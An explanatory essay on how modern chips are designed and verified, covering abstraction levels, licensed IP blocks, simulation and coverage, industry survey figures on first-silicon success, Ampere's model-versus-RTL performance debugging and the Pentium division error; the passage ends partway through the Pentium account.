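# How well engineers understand modern chips, and what this means for verifying AI hardware and software

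## How a modern chip is designed and checked

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit made of transistors, which are switches that represent ones and zeros. Central processing units (CPUs) run general programs. Accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do the arithmetic needed to train and use AI. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Engineers design chips with software called electronic design automation (EDA).

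People drew chips by hand into the 1970s. Technicians cut the layout of Intel's 8080 processor out of red film with craft knives. Software now does the drawing, and chip engineers often say that no one person understands a modern processor. Whether that is a problem depends on what "understands" means and on how engineers manage without such a person. They describe the chip at several levels, each leaving out most of the detail in the one below, and they check the descriptions against one another and against the finished chip.

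### One addition, from program to silicon

A processor's instruction set architecture (ISA) is the published description of what its instructions do, and software relies on it. For example, in RISC-V, an open ISA, the 64-bit add instruction takes whole numbers a and b from two registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and writes (a + b) mod 2⁶⁴ to a third. If the sum needs a 65th bit, the processor discards that bit. The architects who define the ISA and the programmers who use it can ignore where, when and how the processor does the addition.

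The microarchitecture is the set of internal mechanisms by which a particular chip carries out its ISA, and at this level the same addition involves much more. A processor that finished each instruction before starting the next would be very slow. *Why Your CPU Works So Hard* describes the usual remedies. Pipelining splits each instruction into steps, so that steps of many instructions run at once. Programs reuse the same few registers for unrelated purposes, which creates false conflicts, and register renaming removes them by giving each use its own internal slot. When a program branches and the outcome is not yet available, the processor starts down the likelier path and undoes the work if that path proves wrong. The addition may therefore run before instructions that come earlier in the program, or run and have its result discarded. The ISA presents memory as one flat sequence of numbered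 addresses, while the hardware moves copies of data between main memory and several layers of faster storage (caches). Microarchitects can design these mechanisms without considering the gates that will implement them.

Before engineers design a chip's circuits, architects write a model of the chip as an ordinary program and experiment on it. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne® CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, a C++ simulator named Panthera, at Ampere, a company that designs server processors. Panthera works through a recorded list of instructions and computes when each would pass through each stage of the core. It usually doesn't compute the instructions' results, such as the sum from an addition. An instruction-set simulator computes those results exactly but doesn't model the pipeline. People who work with either model can ignore wires,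 voltages and much of the control logic.

Register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in the language SystemVerilog, then describes the logic clock cycle by clock cycle. The addition takes one short line, `sum = a + b`. Most of the code around it determines which two values reach the adder, in which cycle, and what happens if the processor cancels the instruction partway through. Each logic designer knows a particular unit in full detail but can ignore which gates will implement it.

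A synthesis program translates the RTL into gates, elementary logic circuits that it picks from a catalogue of ready-made cells. For the most advanced processes, the catalogue has tens of thousands of cells. The simplest 64-bit adder is a chain of 64 one-bit cells. Each cell takes one bit of a, one bit of b and a carry from its neighbour. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of those three inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two are. This chain is slow because a carry may have to pass through all 64 cells, and at 5 GHz a clock cycle lasts 0.2 nanoseconds. For a fast processor, the program will normally build a larger circuit that works out many carries at once. Engineers at this level trade speed against area and power, and can ignore how software will use the sum. Another tool then proves that the gates and the RTL compute the same function. Wong and colleagues explain that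 engineers repeat this equivalence check after every later transformation because the design tools can introduce errors.

Physical designers turn the list of gates into a layout. Their software places the cells in rows and connects them through 10 to 19 layers of metal. The designers have to make sure that each signal arrives in time, that every cell gets enough voltage, and that the shapes in the layout obey the manufacturer's rules, which for advanced processes fill more than 1,000 pages. They can do this without thinking about the fact that the circuit adds numbers.

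The design company then sends the layout to a foundry such as TSMC, a step called tapeout, and typically gets its first chips 8 to 12 weeks later. Process engineers at the foundry control temperatures, doping and etching, and don't need to know what the circuit computes. The foundry gives its customers a design kit with the electrical properties of its transistors, but even Apple and Nvidia never see the physical details of the manufacturing process. No two transistors come out quite alike, so the adder has to meet its deadline with slow transistors as well as fast ones, across a range of voltages and temperatures.

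Firmware, the software stored in or loaded onto a chip to control its functions, comes last. One kind, microcode, defines complicated instructions as sequences of simpler internal steps. A plain register addition seldom needs microcode, but firmware also sets the adder's voltage and clock speed, and it can switch features off. Firmware engineers work from documented controls and can ignore the circuits behind them. They can change their code after the chip is on sale, so the chip's behaviour is not entirely fixed when it leaves the factory.

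### Blocks from several suppliers

A system-on-chip (SoC) combines processors, memory controllers, accelerators and other blocks on one chip, and almost no company designs all of them. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL in most SoCs is custom work. The rest comes from earlier projects or outside suppliers. An AI company might take processor cores from Arm and the USB, PCIe and memory interfaces from Synopsys, and design only the accelerator in-house. Companies do this mostly to save money, because designing a PCIe controller and showing that it complies with the standard requires a dedicated team.

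Vendors deliver a block with documentation and test benches, and earn a licence fee plus a charge for every chip that contains it. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes this trade and proposes a safer version. Before a sale, the vendor wants to keep its design private and the buyer wants to keep its data private, so neither can properly examine what the other brings. The proposed system lets a buyer check a block's properties without seeing the block.

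Integration engineers connect the blocks to a shared on-chip network, give each a range of addresses, supply clocks, resets and power, and decide which blocks may read which parts of memory. They mostly treat the blocks as finished, and problems tend to arise where the blocks connect. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that even if every block is correct and every protocol is satisfied, the product can still fail when assumptions that different teams checked separately are combined in one system. Siemens sells verification tools and so has a reason to stress this, but the Ampere engineers, who had no such product to sell, report the same thing on a smaller scale. When they put the units of a single core together, they found problems that tests of the separate units had not shown.

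### The checks, in order

Functional verification means checking, before manufacture, that a chip design meets its specification. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey with 604 participants, found that it takes roughly half of project time. Wong and colleagues say it takes up to 70 per cent of the effort, depending on the design.

Engineers do most of this checking by simulation. They write directed tests by hand, for instance to add 1 to the largest 64-bit number and check that the result is 0. For constrained-random tests, they specify only the limits, such as legal addresses and valid instruction formats, and a program generates millions of cases within them, including combinations nobody would have thought to write. Both kinds of test need a source of correct answers, which for processors is a reference model. In the usual arrangement, described in *ISAAC* (Sun,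 Du and colleagues, 2025), the RTL and an instruction-set simulator run the same program in lockstep, software compares their visible behaviour, and any mismatch is a suspected bug. This is meant to catch logic errors, such as an addition that uses an old value because the newer one has not yet reached the register. If the model and the RTL contain the same mistake, however, their results agree and the comparison misses it, a risk that Al-Otoom and colleagues acknowledge for models developed alongside the design.

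Coverage measures how much of a design, or of a list of planned situations, the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the lines run, the branches taken, the signals that have switched between 0 and 1, and the states each control circuit has visited. Functional coverage counts situations that engineers listed beforehand, such as two simultaneous writes to one address. Engineers use both to find gaps in the tests rather than faults in the chip. Sun and colleagues found that coverage of the main pipeline in Rocket, an open RISC-V processor, levelled off early, even with full runs of benchmarks and standard test suites, and that the last small gains came from handwritten tests.

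Full coverage does not show that a design is correct. In the adder, a designer might mistakenly type `sum = a | b`, which combines the numbers bit by bit with a logical OR, instead of `sum = a + b`. The tests might be 0 + 0, the largest number + 0, 0 + 0, 0 + the largest number, and 0 + 0 again. Together they run the line and switch every bit of a, b and sum in both directions, so code coverage reaches 100 per cent. All five tests pass, because OR and addition give different answers only when both inputs have a 1 in the same position, as in 1 + 1, which this chip would compute as 1.

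Engineers would not test an adder this poorly, but similar gaps occur in tests of less familiar logic. Functional coverage helps only with the situations on the list. In Ampere's first-generation core, branch prediction went wrong for code in the upper part of the address space, where operating systems run. Testing did not catch the bug because the early recordings came from user programs. Planting faults on purpose is a partial remedy. *Flexing RISC-V Instruction Subset Processors to Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a processor project that generated altered copies of its RTL to check whether the tests would detect the changes. This method would expose a set of tests that let the OR version through, but it would not reveal a situation that nobody had thought of. Sun and colleagues used their own test generator on a mature processor that had already been through several successful tapeouts,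 and found several previously unknown bugs.

Assertions are statements in the code that must always hold, for example that two instructions never write to the same internal slot in the same cycle. When one fails, the simulator reports it immediately, so engineers don't have to trace a wrong result back through thousands of cycles. Assertions catch violations of internal rules and of protocols between blocks, even when those violations don't affect the test's result. Formal tools can also try to prove that an assertion holds for all inputs, though usually only for a limited part of the chip.

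In emulation, engineers load the RTL onto large arrays of reconfigurable hardware, where it runs at around 50 MHz, about a thousand times faster than in a software simulator. One second of work for a 5 GHz processor takes 100 seconds in emulation and more than a day in a simulator. Engineers can therefore boot firmware and an operating system on the emulated chip and keep them running, which can expose faults that arise between hardware and software or only after a long sequence of events (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, 2026). However, they can't observe the chip's internal signals as well as in a simulator, particularly on the cheaper platforms.

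The first chips from the foundry let engineers run the design at full speed with real memory and devices attached. They look for design errors that earlier checks missed and for electrical problems, such as weak signals, that RTL does not describe. Sometimes the first chip does not boot, and the cause is hard to find. *OpenRISC System-on-Chip Design Emulation* (2016) says the main difficulties include limited access to signals inside the silicon and the lack of a good estimate of how much of a real device the tests have covered. Engineers can work around some faults in firmware. Otherwise the company needs a respin, which means revising the chip and manufacturing it again, and one set of masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. Errors missed at this stage reach customers, and manufacturers publish many of them as errata.

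Manufacturing tests check each copy of the chip for physical defects, such as a broken wire, a short circuit or a transistor that switches too slowly. Designers build in scan chains, extra connections through which a tester can load chosen values into the chip's internal storage and read the results out. To compute these values, software assumes a fault, traditionally that one wire is stuck at 0 or 1. For instance, 1 + 1 comes out as 0 if the adder's lowest carry is stuck at 0, so that pair of inputs exposes the fault. These assumptions match real defects poorly. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, call this stuck-at model "grossly inaccurate" and add that factories can rarely spend more than several minutes testing each chip. Using data from Google's data centres, they estimate that about 5,000 chips in a million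 have defects that factory tests missed or that developed early in use, whereas the industry expects at most 500.

### Why nobody can test every case

Engineers can't make certain that the adder is correct by testing every pair of inputs, because there are too many pairs. Two 64-bit inputs give 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take roughly 10²² years. A million testers working in parallel would still need about 10¹⁶ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

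The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did this calculation decades ago for multiplication on his university's 27-bit machine. In *On the reliability of programs*, he counted 2⁵⁴ cases, which would take some 30,000 years to test at 2¹⁴ a second. He observed that the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, yet programmers need all of them to be right, because they write "a × b" without knowing which values will turn up. Since testing cannot ensure that, he argued, one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure. The chain of one-bit cells shows how much work such a mathematical proof can save. Each cell has three inputs and so eight cases, which anyone can check by hand. If every cell is right and passes its carry to the next, the chain adds correctly at any length, so eight cases and a short argument replace 2¹²⁸ tests.

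An adder on its own has no memory, so the same inputs always give the same output. In a processor, which does have memory, what happens to an instruction can depend on what ran before it. The 31 writable general registers of a 64-bit RISC-V processor hold 1,984 bits, which allow 2¹⁹⁸⁴ combinations, a number of almost 600 digits. Caches, branch predictors and queues of half-finished instructions hold far more bits. Many of the combinations can never occur and many others make no difference to an addition, but nobody can tell which without further reasoning about the design. The order of events also matters. Even with a correct adder, an addition can still be wrong if a memory delay a few instructions earlier let the wrong copy of a value through.

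### What it can mean to understand a chip

People use the phrase in at least four senses, and a chip may be well understood in one sense but poorly understood in another.

In the most literal sense, understanding a chip means that one person knows all of it, from the ISA down to the transistors. The transistor count somewhat exaggerates how much there is to know, since large parts of a chip repeat the same structure. Secrecy is a firmer obstacle than size, and it would keep even someone with a perfect memory from knowing all of a modern SoC. Nobody at the design company has seen the foundry's recipe, and engineers who use a purchased memory controller did not write it.

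In a weaker sense, a team knows the whole chip if every part has someone on the team who can explain it. The team also needs people who can explain how the parts work together. Al-Otoom and colleagues describe a fault in one of Ampere's prefetchers, which are circuits that fetch data before a program requests it. The prefetcher sometimes stayed off after the core switched between its secure and non-secure modes. The engineers who checked for correct logic had not planned to look at performance features across such a switch, and the engineers who checked performance had no tests that switched modes. Both groups were competent, but they found the fault only in finished silicon.

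Understanding a chip can also mean being able to predict its behaviour. Engineers can predict its results well, because the ISA specifies what a + b must be and a reference model computes it. Timing is harder to predict because no independent source gives the right answer. Ampere's engineers compare the speed of their model, Panthera, with that of the RTL on thousands of short runs of about 100,000 instructions. They first aimed for 80 per cent of tests to agree to within 10 per cent, and now aim for 90 per cent of tests. In the prefetcher, tiny timing differences between the model and the RTL changed the order of a few events, which changed one choice and then everything after it. The team could compare the prefetcher's logic only by feeding events recorded from the RTL into the model. Yet their forecasts for standard benchmarks on a complete 192-core server came within 5 per cent of the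 measured speed. These are a company's figures about its own product, but it is plausible that engineers can predict averages even when they cannot predict single events.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a chip means being able to show that it contains nothing unintended. The checks above compare a design with its specification, which mostly lists what should happen. To test for everything else, engineers would first have to write down what must never happen, including effects on timing and power use. Rahman and colleagues list the difficulty of specifying security intent completely among the remaining obstacles to formal verification of SoCs. For example, an adder could return the correct sum every time but also switch off memory protection for one particular pair of 64-bit inputs. Comparing sums would never reveal this, even on that pair, and a random test has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance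 of trying it.

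## What chip engineers and project surveys report

In a 2016 online discussion, an anonymous engineer who claimed a little experience in chip design wrote that almost certainly nobody understands a whole chip down to its gates. According to the engineer, the architects of a processor core understand its pipelines and how its main mechanisms fit together, but they also specialise. Someone who knows the branch predictors to the last bit probably doesn't know the whole instruction scheduler that well, and vice versa. Logic designers know every gate of their own units. The engineer also called some of an architect's work "empirical", because the architect changes something in the simulator, runs it, and sees an unexpected interaction with another mechanism.

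The engineer gave no name, employer or project, so nobody can check whether they ever designed a processor. One person's experience also may not be typical. The account deserves attention mainly because named engineers describe much the same thing.

Jim Keller led processor design at AMD and later ran Intel's silicon engineering group, which had 10,000 people and 60 or 70 SoCs in progress at once. He told Ian Cutress, in *An AnandTech Interview with Jim Keller* (2021), that people "aren't getting any smarter" and so can't keep working across more and more things. He said companies therefore have to build tools and organisations that let people do complicated work. A team of 150 people built the VAX 8800, a computer Keller worked on early in his career, using chips with 200 gates each. Apple's first big custom core was also built by a team of 150, but by then software could place and connect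 2 million gates. Keller thinks an engineer can still usefully talk to only about five colleagues a day.

Some people call Keller the father of AMD's Zen processor design, yet he says he wrote none of its RTL and drew none of its block diagrams. Teams in Austin, Colorado and India worked on different parts of it, and they reused RTL from two older AMD processors, Bulldozer and Jaguar, where it was good enough. AMD later described Zen 3 as a rewrite. Keller, who had left by then, said he wouldn't be surprised if 20 to 80 per cent of its code was old or only slightly modified, and he considers such reuse normal. If he is right, engineers working on a new processor are responsible for a good deal of logic they did not write.

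Dan Luu, who has designed processors, argues in *Why hardware development is hard* that successful design teams depend on people who have done the work before, often together. He reports that every processor start-up he knew of failed if it relied heavily on new graduates and engineers with a few years' experience. His former company, whose core engineers were in their sixties, took about two years and 15 million dollars to get a working chip. A competitor that started around the same time took five years and more than 250 million dollars. The comparison is not quite fair, because the competitor had aimed for a faster chip. Luu's evidence is also limited to companies he happened to know. He also traces one successful team from Digital Equipment Corporation through the start-ups SiByte and PA Semi. Keller worked at all three, so the two accounts draw partly on the same people. Still, if Luu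 is right, a company can lose knowledge of its own chip when engineers leave, even if it keeps all their documents.

Some of the knowledge needed to design a chip is built into the design tools. In a column for IEEE Spectrum, Robert Lucky describes meeting a young engineer who had just designed a chip with more than 2 billion transistors. When Lucky asked how anyone could do that, the engineer eventually credited a large collection of ready-made cells and very good design software. Lucky adds that this software contains rules that many engineers worked out over the years, "intricacies none of them know except collectively". An engineer can follow such a rule and get a working chip without being able to explain why the rule is there.

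These engineers all describe knowledge that is divided among many people. None describes a working circuit that nobody on the team could explain, but nobody asked them for such a case, and they might not volunteer one.

### When divided knowledge is enough

Software engineers argued about the same question in February 2026, because AI had begun to change how they write code. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how complex systems fail, compared four views in a post called *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, which Tanglao (2026) quotes at length. Simon Wardley thought it dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanisms underneath. Adam Jacob thought AI was too useful to give up, even though it moves programmers further from those mechanisms. Bruce Perens said that what Wardley feared had, in a sense, already happened, since many programmers have mistaken ideas about how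 modern processors and operating systems work. Louis Bucciarelli gave the example of the telephone system, which has so many layers in so many places that no one person can understand all of it. Hochstein thought all four were right in their own ways.

Perens's observation is about people who use processors, so it is weak evidence about the people who design them. A programmer may misunderstand how a cache works even when the engineers who designed it understand it well. Bucciarelli's telephone system is more like an SoC, because even the people who build it each know only part of it.

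Lucky replies that an engineer will never know all of engineering and doesn't have to. Engineers divide a problem into parts with well-defined interfaces, and each takes the neighbouring parts for granted. Hochstein (2026) likewise writes in *The Demon of the Gaps* that no individual has to understand how an entire software system works, because its components interact through defined interfaces.

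This is a good argument, and the chain of one-bit adder cells supports it. It holds in general only if every part matches its interface description and the description covers everything about the part that affects its neighbours. Engineers can check the first condition one part at a time. The second is much harder to check, because they would have to look for an effect that nobody wrote down. Apart from its delay and power use, an adder cell has little that a description could omit, but a cache has a great deal, because its contents depend on everything that has used it recently, including instructions that the processor started on a wrong guess and then discarded.

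Keller's experience suggests that engineers can rarely divide a design into the "noninteracting subsystems" that Lucky describes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Jim Keller*, he said that a team might expect to write the code, verify it and put it together, but then find that the combination is complicated and have to be inventive. He told Cutress that before he arrived, Intel had started to split chips designed as single wholes into separate blocks, and that this was not going well. In his view, a company that breaks up such a chip also has to rebuild the pieces. Presumably the original designers had relied on many connections between neighbouring circuits, since nobody had asked them to keep those circuits separate.

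### Where Ampere's model and design disagreed

Al-Otoom and colleagues describe in unusual detail what happens when specialists combine their parts. Over four generations of Ampere's processor core, they investigated why the RTL and Panthera, the architects' simulator, differed in speed. They cover only single cores because Ampere used other methods for problems between cores.

For each test, the engineers divide the RTL's instructions per clock cycle by Panthera's, so a ratio of 1 means agreement. The geometric mean of these ratios can hide large errors. If the RTL is twice as fast as Panthera on one test and half as fast on another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, the same as if the two agreed perfectly. The engineers therefore calculate a second geometric mean after inverting every ratio below 1. In this example it is √(2 × 2) = 2, which means Panthera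 is typically wrong by a factor of two.

To find the cause of a disagreement, they plot the accumulated difference between the RTL and the model as a test runs. In one test, most of the difference arose in five short stretches, one of them around instruction 10,500. Where the line was flat, the two behaved identically. An engineer could compare the logged events just before and after each jump and ignore the thousands of instructions between jumps.

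Some early disagreements came from how the engineers set up the tests. They checked the branch predictor separately against a small simulator, Bobcat, which finishes with each branch before it predicts the next. The real circuit predicts new branches while older ones are still undecided. The RTL tests also added random delays and interruptions, which help find logic errors but made the RTL's results impossible to compare with Bobcat's. The engineers turned the randomness off and added a mode in which the RTL handles one branch at a time. They then ran 11,000 program excerpts containing 500 million branches in total. By the end of the project, the RTL matched the model with 99.9 per cent accuracy. If that figure comes from the one-at-a-time mode, as seems likely, it is good evidence that the engineers knew their prediction rules, but weaker evidence that they could foresee what the predictor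 would do in a busy processor.

They found mistakes in both the RTL and Bobcat. In the RTL, some prediction tables were the wrong size because nobody had updated them after the specification changed. Another circuit discarded the better of two predictions for certain branches. In Bobcat, the list of return addresses (where the program should continue after each subroutine) had unlimited room, which was accurate for 99 per cent of behaviour, but a few Java tests filled the real list. After correcting Bobcat, the engineers found further faults in the RTL that its mistake had hidden. An architect's model can therefore be slightly wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, even though architects think about the chip in terms of that model.

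When the engineers replayed recorded RTL events through the model, they found four bugs in the prefetcher. It used an incorrect formula to choose a position in a table, made a subtraction error, lost requests when it read and wrote its buffer at the same time, and overwrote useful entries while there were still free places. Such bugs slow the chip without changing a program's results, and they are ordinary mistakes that are easy to explain once found.

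The prefetcher and its model never matched completely. The RTL still updated its history table more often than Panthera did, so it switched some prefetching off more often. The team knew this and accepted it because the core's speed was within the limits they had set. They also allowed wider limits for tests with a lot of operating-system activity, which is hard to model. A commercial team stops investigating when the remaining differences no longer matter to the product, so some gaps in its understanding remain only because it had no reason to pursue them.

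One large difference came from instructions that a processor abandons after a wrong prediction. Panthera's recordings contain only completed instructions, so at first it left these out. Abandoned instructions can speed up later work by bringing data into the cache early, or slow it down by pushing useful data out. The engineers reconstructed them as well as they could from the recordings. This increased the number of tests within 10 per cent of the RTL by 4.4 per cent and more than halved the error in the most extreme cases. But they found that the correction made hardly any difference for long runs on a full server.

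Al-Otoom and colleagues found that predictions for short, simple tests are usually either almost perfect or far off, while predictions for longer excerpts that use many mechanisms are often accurate because the effects average out. An engineer who correctly predicts the speed of a large program may therefore still be wrong about several of the mechanisms that produce it.

The clearest example of an unexpected interaction involved power saving. A processor can stop the clock in idle circuits, which should never change its speed. The engineers ran 500 excerpts with the feature on and off, and a few speeds differed. Hundreds of switches control the feature in different parts of the core, so the engineers tried half of them, then half of those, and so on, which takes about nine rounds for 500 switches. This led them to a circuit that chooses which data enters the second-level cache next. Its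 choice depended partly on a power-saving signal, when it should have depended only on which data was ready. Cache designers would not expect power saving to affect the order of the data, but the engineers could find the fault without thinking of that possibility.

After such a search, the team calls in the specialist for the relevant unit. Ampere has automated much of this for the daily tests. A program picks the measurement that deviates most from the model's forecast, looks up which unit it belongs to, and sends the problem to an engineer responsible for that unit. The unit it identifies is usually related to the cause, but it can be the wrong one when a problem in one place has its largest effect in another. Dividing knowledge among specialists works well here when a fault stays within one unit, but takes more effort when a fault crosses between two.

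Ampere's engineers report three faults of this kind that they found only once they had finished chips. Two were the errors in branch prediction for operating-system code and in the prefetcher that stayed off. The third was in memory tagging, a security feature that labels pieces of memory so that the processor can detect wrong accesses. This fault slowed loads that needed data from a recent store. The engineers attribute the misses to gaps in their tests, which fits the details they give. But they can only list the faults they eventually noticed, and a fault that slows one rare program by 1 per cent could remain in the chip for good.

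Overall, the Ampere paper supports the anonymous engineer's remark about empirical work. Its engineers say their most fruitful ideas for later cores came from people investigating why the RTL and the model gave different results. They learned how their processor behaved partly by building and measuring it. The paper also shows that they could usually explain a surprise once they investigated, though a company that chooses which cases to publish will probably prefer the ones it solved.

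### How often the first chip is good enough

The main source for the industry as a whole is a survey that Siemens EDA runs with the Wilson Research Group. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on integrated circuits (ICs) or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for a particular purpose. The other 284 worked on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

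In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, writes that only 5 per cent of IC/ASIC participants reported first-silicon success, meaning that the chip went into production without a respin. This was down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. He adds that the overwhelming majority needed several versions. Because an FPGA needs no new masks when its logic changes, Siemens EDA instead asked FPGA teams about bugs that reached production, and found that these had also become more common.

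If all 320 people answered the question, 5 per cent is 16 people. In a random sample of that size, a 5 per cent result would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 8 per cent, so chance alone probably does not explain the fall. However, the participants were not a random sample, and Siemens EDA has changed how it finds them.

| Study year | First-silicon success | How participants were recruited |
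|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 32% | industry lists |
| 2022 | about 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | sample provider |

The 2020 figure is from Siemens (2021). Siemens reported that the share of projects that succeeded with their first chip in 2022 was the lowest in twenty years, after a long period at about 30 per cent.

Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that between 2007 and 2022 the survey recruited people from industry lists, including the members of Siemens's own training site, Verification Academy. Since 2024, a company that supplies survey participants has recruited them, and they have had to show relevant experience. The recurring questions kept their wording, but the new participants seem to include more people responsible for whole systems, and Siemens EDA warns against treating results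 from before and after the change as equivalent. The fall from 24 to 14.4 per cent could therefore come partly or entirely from asking different people. The change in recruitment can't explain the falls from 32 to 24 per cent and from 14.4 to 5 per cent, because each compares two studies that recruited in the same way.

Another weakness of the 2024 study is that an unusually large number of participants skipped certain questions. In 2026, most questions had 0 to 5 per cent of answers missing, and the worst had about 10 per cent. If the question about respins was one of those skipped in 2024, the 14.4 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, and so is the size of the latest fall.

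The mix of projects may also have changed. Siemens EDA reports more participants from CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects, which are probably among the hardest to get right. An increase in their share would lower the average first-time success rate even if no type of project had become less successful. If, to use invented rates, 2 per cent of accelerator-class projects and 20 per cent of all others succeed first time, the share of accelerator-class projects would have to rise from about 31 to 83 per cent in two years to bring the average down from 14.4 to 5 per cent. With any plausible rates, the mix seems more likely to explain part of the fall than all of it.

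Siemens also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells verification tools. According to Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company wrote the questions, paid Wilson to run the survey and analysed the answers. When Siemens (2026) announced a set of AI agents for verification in February 2026, it claimed that design complexity was growing faster than engineers' productivity. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens executive using the title's words to describe the 2024 figure in connection with the company's new tools. But Siemens had the same interest during the twenty years in which it reported a steady 30 per cent, so the interest doesn't explain why the figure fell. Foster himself writes that the study does not establish a cause.

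So fewer projects probably succeed with their first chip now than in 2020, but how many fewer is uncertain. The table is not a precise measurement of one industry over six years.

### What a respin says about understanding

The reported causes of respins only partly support the idea that first-silicon success is low because engineers no longer understand what they build. Logic or functional flaws were the most common contributor in 2020. Siemens also counted safety features as a contributor in 11 per cent of cases that year and security features in 10 per cent. Logic or functional flaws were still the most common contributor in 2024, but eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design* reports that their share was stable or falling, while problems with manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. For 2026, Siemens EDA lists firmware, power,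 clocking and timing among the other contributors.

Foster concludes that engineers now have to verify much more than they used to. He may be right, but the change in recruitment could also explain some of the apparent increase. Someone responsible for a whole system is more likely to hear about a firmware or security problem than someone who verifies a single block. In its 2022 study, the last to use the old method, Siemens found that safety and security flaws were becoming less common as a cause. They appeared to rise only after the survey began reaching more people with system-wide jobs.

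Even a logic flaw does not have to come from poor understanding. Ampere's engineers knew how large the branch predictor tables should be, but nobody resized them, and the finished chip would have had a flaw if the tests had missed the mistake. A yield problem may mean that the factory's transistors vary more than expected, while the design is as intended. Whether to respin is also partly a business decision, so the same fault can lead to a respin at one company but not at another. Luu estimates that a minor bug found in production takes three months and millions of dollars to fix, so a company will often leave a fault in place or work around it in firmware.

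Inexperience may also be a cause. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and have started to design their own. This would be expected if Luu is right about experience. Inexperience as a cause would mean that many newcomers understand their chips less well than established teams do, which is different from chips having become too complicated for anyone to understand.

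First-silicon success doesn't prove that engineers understand a chip either. The survey counts a chip as a success if it goes into production unchanged, whatever faults it still contains. A careful team may find a problem in its first chips and order a respin, while a less careful team ships the same problem to customers. We can infer from the rate how often companies found a problem they considered worth the cost of fixing, but not whether anyone could explain it or whether the chips contain functions that no one looked for.

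The effort companies put into checking is perhaps better evidence of how far engineers trust their own understanding. According to SemiWiki, the survey found that the number of design engineers grew by 50 per cent between 2014 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers grew by 144 per cent. By 2022 a typical project had as many verifiers as designers, which implies about three verifiers for every five designers in 2014. The designers said they spent about half of their time on verification. If the verifiers spent all of theirs on it, about three quarters of the engineers' working time went into checking the design. The survey's figure of roughly half of project time is lower, but it measures something different, and people chose their own job titles. Even so, most projects in the 2026 study were behind schedule.

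eeNews Europe also reports from the 2024 survey that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins. That would be encouraging if the methods were the reason. Companies that can afford them may also have more experienced engineers, so the comparison needs more support than a survey can give it.

### AI in verification

The survey included figures on AI for the first time in 2026. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants report using AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 per cent describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8 per cent may include participants who do not use language models to check their chips.

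Respondents most often used AI to debug designs and find the causes of failures, to write tests and the code that runs them, and to analyse coverage. The benefits they mentioned most were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or explaining its output, but not cost. These are users' reports about their own work, and they don't show that the chips contain fewer errors. The low rate of first-silicon success in the same survey doesn't show that AI made matters worse, either, because teams with difficult projects may be the quickest to try new tools.

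Ampere's engineers want AI agents to monitor the daily test results, run follow-up experiments and narrow down the possible causes. They would leave the final explanation to people, because they say they have learned the most about their processor from that step. But the survey's participants already use AI for root-cause analysis more than for almost anything else. A tool that found and repaired every disagreement between model and RTL might give a team a better chip, but the engineers would have fewer chances to discover that they had misunderstood the chip.

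## What mathematical proof has established about chips

Surveys can't settle whether formal verification makes chips more reliable. Detailed accounts of single projects are better evidence, especially when engineers also report what their proofs missed. Much of Intel's formal verification work stems from an error that testing didn't catch.

### The Pentium division error

In October 1994, a number theory professor named Nicely found that computers with Intel's Pentium processor got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. His older computers gave the right answer. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) works out the contents of the faulty circuit from the pattern of transistors seen under a microscope.

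The Pentium computes a quotient two bits at a time. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d, picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and calculates the next remainder as 4(p − qd). The negative digits let it correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, just as 3 tens minus 1 makes 29. The method works as long as p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If p/d is 2.5 and the processor picks 2, the next ratio is 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within the limits. If it picks 0, the next ratio is 10, and no later digit can bring the ratio back within the limits.

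The processor used a table with 2,048 entries to pick the digit. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Intel said a script had dropped them while copying the table into the circuit. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this. The circuit looks up entries using a shortened remainder that can be up to 1/8 too low, so the designers had to move some of the table's boundaries by 1/8. They seem to have moved one boundary by mistake, which removed 16 entries. Eleven of these did no harm because the rest of the table happens to keep divisions from reaching them. The missing entries follow the wrong boundary so closely that a copying error seems unlikely.

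Robert Colwell, who worked on Intel's next processor, gave a different account, which is probably not true. He said that managers wanted a smaller circuit, engineers relied on a faulty proof to shrink the table, and testers trusted the proof. In his account, the table came from the Intel 486, but the 486 had no such table. The Pentium's circuit also had eight empty rows, so the engineers cannot have been very short of space.

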